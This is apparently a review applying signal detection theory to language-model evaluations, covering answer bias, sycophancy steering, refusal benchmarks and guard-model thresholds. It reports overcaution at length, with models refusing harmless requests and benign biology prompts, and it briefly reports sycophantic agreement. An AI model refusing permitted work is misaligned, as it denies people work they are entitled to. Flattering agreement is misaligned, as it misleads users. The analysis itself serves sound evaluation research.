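| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

On this reading, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no preference. All five choose the first option less often when the question takes a yes/no form. Some of that drop may come from answer order, because Braun always listed that option first in the neutral wording.

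Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied the same logic to personality and risk questionnaires in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with an item about worrying counts towards the trait, and agreeing with an item about keeping cool counts against it. If answers are measured from the midpoint of the scale, and t is the trait and b is the bias, the average answer is b + t on the first kind of item and b − t on the reversed kind. Half the difference between these averages is the trait, and half their sum is the bias.

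Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between 56 models on five personality traits, compared with 9% to 16% among about 21,000 people. Some models favored the high end of the scale, others favored the low end, and five gave the same number for every item. This consistency could easily be mistaken for a stable personality. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, the average correlation between items fell to near zero.

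### The competence floor

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, also found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Their 14,320 prompts test inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". It is valid to infer that someone who will probably be at a party might be there, and invalid to infer the reverse. Each inference appears in an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), so that "yes" is sometimes the right answer for valid inferences and sometimes for invalid ones. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

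| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | 0.997 (right answer "yes") | 0.160 (right answer "no") |
| Invalid inference | 0.030 (right answer "no") | 0.878 (right answer "yes") |

Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, with an average of 0.94 on the two "yes" cells and 0.095 on the two "no" cells. The competence floor is the lower of these averages, here 0.095. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that flips a coin has a floor of 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. The small Qwen3 model leaned heavily towards "yes", while Granite 3.2 8B leaned towards "no", getting 89% of the "no" cases right but only 29% of the "yes" cases. On the hardest inference, 13 models leaned towards "yes" and 16 towards "no".

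The floor is the lower of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. It makes a one-sided model easy to spot, but it doesn't measure discrimination, because it falls whenever the threshold moves far from the middle. Gemma 3 270M has a higher floor than Granite, 0.41 against 0.29. But d' calculated from the same averages is about 0 for Gemma, which was guessing, and about 0.6 for Granite, which could tell the cases apart to some extent but leaned strongly towards "no".

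### Flattery and true statements

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users to please them. One proposed remedy is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) built such a vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed. Testers usually judge a vector like this by whether the model agrees less with users' opinions, but a vector that made the model disagree regardless of the opinion would also pass that test.

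In Buchan's dual-stance test, the user states each side of 25 topics in a separate conversation, with 20 trials per statement. At baseline the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so its agreement reflected a stable preference rather than flattery. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with both sides. Six other topics had a clear factual answer, such as whether the Earth is flat or round.

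Steering reduced agreement by 88.9% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides. In the comparison Buchan matched for baseline agreement, it also reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 14.3%. Before steering, agreement was 93.2% on the topics and 95.7% on the correct statements. Agreement with false factual statements started below 6% and could hardly fall further, so a test using only those statements would have shown no side effect.

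The no-treatment trials show that the model would otherwise have agreed with the true statements. Buchan also steered with a random vector on some of the items, which produced a gap of only 7.3 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 74.6 for the real vector. Disturbing the activations is therefore not enough to produce the pattern.

On the z scale, the vector moved agreement on the flattery topics more than three times as far as agreement with true statements, so it did more than make disagreement uniformly more likely. But how much it reduced agreement with true statements depended on the prompt. The main experiment told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. The neutral prompt had also nearly eliminated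 the flattery without any steering, with agreement on those topics at only 5%. Buchan tested one small model in detail, and the same method barely worked on a second, so these figures show what a one-sided test can miss but are weak evidence about steering in general.

### How controls fail

A reversed question can introduce a bias. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which have the same right answer if read literally. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. English speakers often use the second wording to invite agreement, so the model may have understood it that way. A tester who used the second wording as the reversed question would have recorded a preference for "yes" that did not appear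 with the first.

Reversing the question and swapping the answers may still leave a bias hidden, because a "yes" combines a word, a position on the page and an affirmative verdict. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a tendency to avoid affirming from a preference for the word "no" by repeating yes/no questions as multiple choice. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied all three in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas. Huang asked whether a model approved or opposed, put "yes" first or second, and in another version replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

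Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative means towards "no". Of this, −0.70 followed the word and −0.21 followed the position. When the answers had neutral labels, it had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42, the largest of any model. In a yes/no question, a bias against the word "yes" could offset a bias towards affirming, so a test whose only control was reversing the questions would have rated Luna among the least biased models. However, the 0.42 was measured with labelled answers and may not fully apply to yes/no questions.

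Controls that are too easy also miss biases. Huang models the probability of an answer as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is how strongly the model favours one side, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. Let m be 0.3 and s be 0.2. On a question where the model is undecided (θ = 0), reversing the wording moves the probability from 82% to 18%. On one where it is nearly certain (θ = 0.9), the same push moves it only from 99.8% to 95.3%. A model that correctly denies that Paris is in Germany could still have a strong pull towards "yes" on uncertain questions, such as whether it has noticed something unusual. A useful "no" control has to be about as hard for the model as the target question.

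The control should also have a format similar to the evaluation's. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within either type. In Huang's data, one Gemini model's position preference reversed when the labels changed. A correction estimated on one type of question may therefore be too small, or have the wrong sign, on another.

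A treatment that adds material to the prompt also makes it longer, which is easy to overlook. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether length explained the effect of an attached image by replacing the image with neutral text of the same length. In 11 of 15 model settings, the text had much less effect than the image or the opposite effect, so added length was not the main cause, but it remains a possible explanation in the other four. With a filler passage of fixed length, Gemma-3-12B's criterion moved 0.87 towards refusal, compared with 0.69 with the image.

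A hard task can look easy when the two sets of examples being compared come from different sources. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of studies that train software to spot lies in text, estimates an accuracy of 62.0% on data from offline experiments and 96.5% on data from mixed sources. The mixed group has only six studies, which may differ in other ways, but if most of the lies come from one collection and most of the truths from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the collection. Tests of whether models can tell evaluation transcripts from real ones have the same problem. Matching individual cases on wording and length is not enough if the two sets still differ in who wrote them, when, or why.

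## Do models that refuse more also tell harmful requests apart better?

Until 2023, most safety tests for chatbots measured only how readily a model helped with harmful requests, so models that refused more scored better. Then users began to notice models refusing plainly harmless questions. When a tester asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

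Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on those questions alone, so the researchers also edited them into 200 harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person. They labelled every response by hand as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. They tested GPT-4, and ran Llama 2 and a small Mistral model with and without a safety-minded system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message).

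| Model | Harmless: full refusals (partial) | Harmful: full refusals (partial) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% (15.6%) | 97.5% (2.5%) | 2.99 | −0.42 |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% (21.6%) | 99.5% (0.5%) | 2.74 | −1.06 |
| Mistral, no system prompt | 0.8% (0.8%) | 23.5% (12.5%) | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Mistral, guardrail prompt | 9.6% (9.2%) | 87.5% (9%) | 2.44 | 0.08 |
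| GPT-4 | 6.4% (2%) | 97.5% (2%) | 3.43 | −0.21 |

The values of d' and c here come from full refusals, with the usual small correction to the counts. Llama 2's system prompt raised its refusal rate by two percentage points on harmful questions and 24 on harmless ones, so its main effect was to lower the criterion. Mistral's guardrail prompt also lowered the criterion greatly, but it seems to have improved discrimination as well.

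That improvement may come from the formula for d'. Counting partial refusals as refusals gives each version of the Mistral model a second, looser threshold, which makes four pairs of rates in all. Plotted as z(H) against z(FA), the four points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1.75. The measure d_a, which allows the two evidence curves to have different widths, is between 2.33 and 2.39 at every point. If this is right, the guardrail prompt only moved the threshold, and d' rose because the evidence from harmless questions varies more than the evidence from harmful ones. The greater variation is plausible because the test's harmless questions range from the address of the White House to killing people in a video game. But the slope is uncertain because the model without a system prompt refused only two harmless questions fully and two more partially.

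### A correlation of 0.89

By 2024 the newest models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger and harder test. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones, and the researchers added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that refuse indiscriminately. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Cui and colleagues concluded that most models simply trade over-refusal for safety.

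The equal-variance model shows roughly what such a correlation implies. In that model z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c, so a difference in c moves both rates in the same direction and a difference in d' moves them in opposite directions. If d' and c vary independently from model to model, the correlation between the two z values is

r = (V_c − V_d/4) / (V_c + V_d/4)

where V_c and V_d are the variances of c and d'. An r of 0.89 requires the standard deviation of c to be about twice that of d'. This is only a rough figure, since Cui and colleagues correlated ranks and not z values.

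Models that refuse harmless prompts at the same rate can still differ a lot in discrimination. GPT-3.5 Turbo (the January 2024 version) and GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62.1% of the harmful ones and GPT-4 Turbo refused 96.5%. Their d' values are 1.45 and 2.95, respectively.

Absolute values of d' on this test can be misleading. Cui and colleagues kept a prompt in the hard set only if several leading models had refused it, which makes those models look worse than they would on ordinary harmless prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard harmless prompts and 98.1% of the harmful ones, for a d' of only 0.73. The vote to screen out harmful prompts also let some through, about 1.8% by the researchers' estimate, and selecting prompts that models refuse probably raised that share in the hard set. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the three voters,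 which might have favoured it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was another and refused 88.0% of the hard harmless prompts.

Cui and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. Its d' stayed near 1.4, while c fell from 0.42 to about −1.2. Mistral Large's refusals rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones, which raised its d' from 1.9 to about 2.3. Defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) also mostly raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

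### Seventy-two system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested system prompts on a much larger scale, using eight families of prompt with different priorities. A "refuse" prompt puts preventing harm first, an "answer" prompt puts direct help first, and a "clarify" prompt tells the model to check what the user means. The other five concern evidence, safe alternatives, the priority of conflicting instructions, untrusted text, and the analysis of harmful text. The researchers wrote each family at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt names the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one states when it applies, and the clearest adds instructions for doubtful cases.

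Ten models with downloadable weights received the same 850 requests under every prompt: XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful questions, and another 400 harmful requests from the widely used HarmBench collection. Three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 of the XSTest questions because of the cost.

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with average d' ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the prompts' effects using partial η², the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. They repeated the analysis on two subsets.

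| Models and requests | Prompt family, effect on d' | Prompt family, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d' | Clarity, effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all their requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
| Ten open models, 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |

All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts, where the average c was .302, than under "answer" prompts, where it was .553. Clearer instructions also lowered c, from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for the clearest, but d' did not differ significantly across the three (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). For a model with these averages, going from the vaguest prompts to the clearest raises refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. A company that tested only harmful requests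 would see this as a five-point improvement in safety.

Prompts also affected discrimination, but less than they affected the criterion. "Answer" prompts gave a d' of 2.46, compared with 2.28 for "clarify" prompts and 2.25 for "evidence" prompts. Changing d' by 0.21, the largest of these gaps, moves each rate by only about 0.1 on the z scale, while changing c by 0.25, the gap between "refuse" and "answer" prompts, moves each rate by the full 0.25. On that scale, prompts moved the criterion nearly two and a half times as far as discrimination. Models were least inclined to refuse under "answer" prompts, which had the highest c, yet they discriminated better under those prompts than under "clarify" or "evidence" prompts.

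Some of the difference in d' may come from the scoring. Under "clarify" prompts, 47.4% of responses were clarifying questions, compared with 32.3% under the other prompt families. (Both figures include requests from a third benchmark, IHEval, which the signal detection analysis excludes.) Clarifying questions count as non-refusals, so they lower the hit rate when they replace refusals of harmful requests. Refusals with a safe alternative also count as non-refusals. The labelling model often missed these, matching a human rater's label on 5 of 27, though only six of the 22 disagreements changed whether a response counted as a refusal.

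Unequal variance is less of a worry here than in the Mistral example. If one curve were much wider than the other, d' would rise or fall steadily with c. But d' was relatively high both under "answer" prompts, where c was highest, and under the clearest prompts, where c was low. Each model has nine operating points, one for each family of system prompts and one with no system prompt, so Gupta and Tanwisuth could have estimated the slope of each z-ROC, though the estimates would have been imprecise because the prompts moved the criterion so little.

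The main result is at least as strong in the ten models that answered all 850 requests, so the small samples for the three proprietary models don't explain it. Those small samples do make the ranking of models unreliable. Only eight questions in the 28-question subset were harmful, and Gemini's d' of 4.08 is close to the highest value that so few questions can give. The scoring also left out replies that a provider's own filter had blocked, although a user would experience them as refusals. For the open models, two-thirds of the harmful requests came from HarmBench and had no harmless twin, so a model could have distinguished many of them from harmless requests by style.

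The two lowest d' scores, 1.18 and 0.98, may simply reflect a limit on response length. They belong to versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. Gupta and Tanwisuth limited these responses to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Many may have ended before the model reached a decision, and an unfinished chain of reasoning is hard to classify as a refusal.

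### When discrimination does change

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench, with and without a blank image attached. The image clearly moved the criterion in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. Discrimination fell in eight settings, rose in three and did not clearly change in the other 11. The harmless requests are necessary to distinguish a change in criterion from a change in discrimination.

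| Model | Image | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | None | 90.7% | 22.9% | 2.06 | −0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | Blank | 71.0% | 3.0% | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| Pixtral-12B | None | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral-12B | Blank | 23.8% | 4.2% | 1.02 | 1.22 |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by about 20 points in MiMo and 24 in Pixtral, but the two models changed in different ways that a test using only harmful requests would miss. MiMo also stopped refusing most of the harmless requests it had refused before, and a stricter threshold could restore its safety. Pixtral refused slightly more harmless requests while missing many more harmful ones, so its discrimination got worse. A stricter threshold would restore its lost refusals only by increasing over-refusal.

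Training can change either sensitivity or the criterion, at least for a related decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests whether models know when a situation calls for action, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. The researchers found a direction in a model's activations that made the model readier to act when added, then trained the original model to imitate the answers it gave with that direction added. In four models from three developers, this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, and a random direction of the same size did not have this effect. The new criterion carried over to six outside benchmarks, where accuracy rose if the model had been too cautious and fell if it had been too ready to act. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity, but it also moved the criterion.

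If refusal training works the same way, rewarding refusals in general will mostly move the threshold, and better discrimination will require examples in which the right answer depends on the details of the request. This is still a guess, because the study did not train models to refuse. It did find a large difference between two releases of the same size. One version of Mistral-Small-24B was strongly reluctant to act (2.18 on the paper's scale, where 0 is neutral), and another was too ready to act (−1.10).

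### Biology prompts at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench*, published in May 2026, provides the clearest case of a model that refuses often but discriminates badly. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples, each of which sets the same kind of protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. For example, a triple might ask for molecules that bind to a human protein (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) and a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning that the research could serve medicine or weapons). Nineteen models answered each prompt five times, and three judge models classified the answers. The share of direct and indirect refusals ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

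*RefusalBench* treats a refusal of a dual-use prompt as a hit and a refusal of a benign one as a false alarm, and ranks models by Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The table adds d' and c for eight of the models, ordered by overall refusal rate.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | .038 | 0.30 | −1.51 |
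| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | .234 | 2.14 | −1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | .667 | 3.29 | −1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | .671 | 3.30 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | .298 | 0.95 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | .787 | 2.75 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | .379 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | .132 | 0.80 | 1.35 |

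Kimi refused more than any other model and barely distinguished a human protein from a controlled toxin. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. A low refusal rate doesn't indicate good discrimination either, as Gemini's row shows. Several models at the bottom of the panel refused so few prompts of any kind that their discrimination is impossible to measure.

J depends on the threshold, so it ranks GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 even though GPT-5.5's d' is less than half that of Opus 4.7. It is also unclear whether Grok discriminates best. Opus 4.5 has a higher d', but it refused every dual-use prompt, so its d' depends on the correction for perfect scores. That correction gets smaller as the number of trials grows, and the 235 dual-use trials here are five repeats of 47 prompts. If each prompt counts only once, d' falls to about 2.74 for Opus 4.5 and 2.63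 for Grok, a difference too small to rank them.

### Did Claude Opus 4.7 get worse at telling requests apart?

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% and J fell by 65%, which *RefusalBench* describes as a 65% reduction in discrimination quality. d' falls by about 35%, which seems at first to support a milder version of that claim.

These rates can't show whether discrimination fell. All three Opus versions refused the dual-use prompt in all 235 trials, so the correction gives them the same hit rate, 99.8%, and the whole drop in d' comes from the benign prompts. Suppose Opus 4.7 has the same d' as Opus 4.5 (3.30) but a much lower threshold for refusing. It would then refuse 76.6% of benign prompts and all but about one in 35,000 dual-use ones. In 235 trials, that would look the same as the observed result, and J would fall by just as much.

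Refusal rates on the borderline prompts are further from 100%, rising from 91.5% to 96.2%, but they aren't enough to answer the question. In pooled results, the four Anthropic models refused every type of borderline task 100% of the time except writing analysis code, which they refused 35% of the time. A d' calculated from the borderline tier would therefore mostly reflect how the models treat five coding prompts.

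A comparison of individual prompts gives some support to the idea that Opus 4.7 has a lower threshold for refusing. Going by the majority of the five trials, it refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If its judgements had only become noisier, it would probably have answered some prompts that Opus 4.6 refused. But the same pattern would appear if Opus 4.7 overestimated the danger of ordinary biology without raising its estimate for dual-use prompts, which would be a loss of discrimination. Distinguishing between these explanations would require dual-use prompts that Opus 4.6 sometimes answered. Either way, researchers who worked on human proteins got many more refusals, and the test showed no benefit in return.

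The refusals may come from a filter around the model rather than from the model itself. *RefusalBench* found the same reason code on 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals and interprets this as a sign of standard refusal templates and possibly of such a filter. Changing the system prompt hardly affected Opus 4.7, which refused between 94.4% and 100% of a 36-prompt subset under four sets of instructions. By contrast, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the instructions told it to decline anything that could help someone develop harmful biological agents. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts shift the criterion may therefore not hold for services that screen requests separately. *RefusalBench* also counts blocked replies as refusals, while Gupta and Tanwisuth exclude them, so the two papers' results for Claude models are not comparable.

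### Where do partial answers go?

A model can do part of a task, leave out the sensitive steps and add a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave such partial answers to 64.3% of dual-use prompts, answered 16.2% fully, and directly or indirectly refused 17.0%. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them but answered 36.2% only partially. Nine of the 18 leading models in the panel refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least a tenth.

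Counting partial answers as compliance makes these models appear insensitive to risk. Counting them as refusals is also misleading, because many were incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the 540 partial answers that the nine models gave to dual-use prompts, only 32.4% mentioned safety policy, dual use or biosecurity. Across the whole panel, hedged or deflecting answers were slightly more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%). Adding them to the refusals raises the pooled refusal rate from 20.0% to 38.0% on benign prompts and from 41.8% to 55.3% on dual-use prompts. The separation between the two tiers (d') falls from 0.63 to 0.44, and the criterion (c) falls from 0.52 to 0.09.

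In XSTest, counting partial refusals as refusals also lowers c, by 0.30 to 0.72 depending on the model. The largest drop is for Llama 2 without a system prompt, and it exceeds the effect of adding the system prompt (0.64). Two papers could therefore differ on whether a model is cautious only because they score an answer with a warning differently. A partial refusal in XSTest can contain everything the user asked for, since the label covers a response that first declines to discuss "killing time" and then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport.

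A single cut-off discards information in these answers. Publishing the full distribution of answers for each kind of request would let readers choose their own cut-off. It would also give them several points on an ROC curve if the answer categories form a true scale from compliance to refusal. It is doubtful that clarifying questions fit such a scale, because they may come from confusion as easily as from caution. Someone also has to read the partial answers on dangerous subjects. *RefusalBench* notes that these could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information, and leaves sorting them to a later version.

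### Which requests should a model refuse?

Signal detection analysis requires labelling each request as harmful or not, and people disagree about those labels for dual-use research. *RefusalBench* describes its prompts as legitimate research, yet it scores a refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Such a refusal could block useful work, since a molecule that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of a treatment for poisoning. But the paper also cites work in which protein-design software produced variants of hazardous proteins that slipped past the screening of DNA orders, so a model's refusal may provide protection that later checks can't. The paper leaves open whether strict filters prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct research, and says that experts would have to judge whether each refusal was warranted.

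J can also be scored with the benchmark's 15 extra prompts as the positive cases. These prompts ask openly for something harmful and give no medical or defensive reason. *RefusalBench* reports this J with the benign prompts as the negative cases. Someone who thinks models should help with all 141 research prompts would count them all as negative, and the last column shows J scored that way.

| Model | J: dual-use against benign | J: openly harmful against benign | J: openly harmful against all 141 |
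|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | .787 | .970 | .537 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .671 | .671 | .250 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .379 | .064 | −.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .234 | .234 | .091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | .132 | .922 | .882 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | .064 | .889 | .866 |

Gemini's d' against the benign prompts is 0.80 when the dual-use prompts are the positive cases, which makes it look almost indifferent to risk. Using the openly harmful prompts as the positive cases raises its d' to 3.43, the best in the panel, although its answers are the same. GPT-5.4 Mini's d' falls with the same change because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones, a pattern that is hard to defend on any view of dual-use research.

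The openly harmful prompts are an easier and less controlled comparison. There are only 15, they use different templates from the research prompts, and a simple phrase-matching program scored the answers. A model could do well by reacting to openly malicious wording and still help someone who describes the same project as medicine. The matched triples avoid that problem, but their score depends on the assumption that a responsible model would refuse the dual-use version. Of the 19 models, only Grok both had a J above .5 under all three scorings and refused more than half of the dual-use prompts, but its score drops by a third if those refusals are counted as mistakes.

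## How much of a harmful-content classifier's score depends on its threshold?

Many AI services run a separate classifier, called a guard model, that checks users' requests, the main model's replies, or both. It typically scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the service blocks the text or sends it to a human reviewer if the score reaches a threshold. Iris Content Guard, from the company Reflection, gives each text 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default flags the text if any score is at least 0.5. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.5 as a starting point and advises users to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

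Other guard models write a verdict instead. A Llama Guard model's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and if the model always writes the more likely word, its probability threshold is one half. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local linguistic contexts, turns that word's probability into a score, so a tester can try other thresholds.

Some guard models check a reply while the main model is still writing it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduced ResponseGuard, which runs after every sentence and stops the reply once the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. False alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 3.3% per check would stop 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence replies.

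### What accuracy and F1 describe

Papers on guard models usually report accuracy or F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, which is another name for the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy and F1 both describe the verdicts at one threshold, on a test with one particular share of harmful texts.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks into one test, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The table shows results for four models, with d' and c calculated from the two rates.

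| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 75.1% | 5.7% | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 92.5% | 27.2% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 45.9% | 9.8% | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 92.3% | 84.8% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma are two points apart in accuracy, but Gemma flags nearly five times as many harmless items. Hu points out that OLMo and Llama fail in opposite directions, OLMo by missing harmful content and Llama by flagging almost everything. Llama also discriminates less well than OLMo. In the equal-variance model, moving each threshold to the midpoint would raise OLMo's accuracy to about 72% but Llama's only to about 58%, so a better threshold would not make Llama a good moderator. These values of d' may be somewhat low, because they pool seven benchmarks and a model's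 threshold may differ between them.

### When harmful messages are rare

Balanced tests make false alarms look less important than they are in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a balanced test, 99% of the texts it flags are harmful. Now suppose only one message in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 messages, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

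| | Half of messages harmful | One in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 | 94% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

The classifier's d' (3.61) and c (0.52) are the same in both columns. Accuracy rises because nearly all the messages are now harmless, and a classifier that flagged nothing would be even more accurate, at 99.9%.

Guard models for Polish show the same effect on real traffic. *Baszta* (2026) quotes an earlier comparison in which Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.7% on messages from real users and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had 11.4%. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of the messages, which implies that at least 2.2% were harmful. If 2.2% were harmful, a classifier that caught them all and flagged 17.5% of the harmless messages would have a precision of 11.4%. On one of the test sets in *Baszta*, where 43.7% of the items are harmful, the same classifier would have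 a precision of 82%. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms may also come from its broader definition of harm, which covers privacy and elections. *Baszta* concludes that a ranking of guard models from one mix of content does not hold for another.

### Where should the threshold go?

The best threshold depends on how common harmful messages are and on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of messages that are harmful, and x the evidence from one message. Flagging the message is cheaper on average than passing it when

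P(harmful given x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the first probability divided by the second is [p/(1 − p)] × L(x). Here L(x), the likelihood ratio, is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve. The service should therefore flag the message when L(x) is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

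This rule holds for curves of any shape. For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of L(x) is d' times the distance of x from the midpoint between them, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d'

If one message in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 999/100, or 9.99, and its logarithm is 2.30. The best c for the classifier with a d' of 3.61 is then 0.64. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages at this weighting of misses against false alarms and at two others.

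| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Harmful messages caught (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 46 | 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 88 | 730 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 96 | 3,560 | 3% |

A good threshold can therefore have low precision. The original threshold, with a precision of 8%, is best if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. The first row is the least certain because it assumes that the harmless scores follow a bell curve far into the tail. Checking a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of harmless messages.

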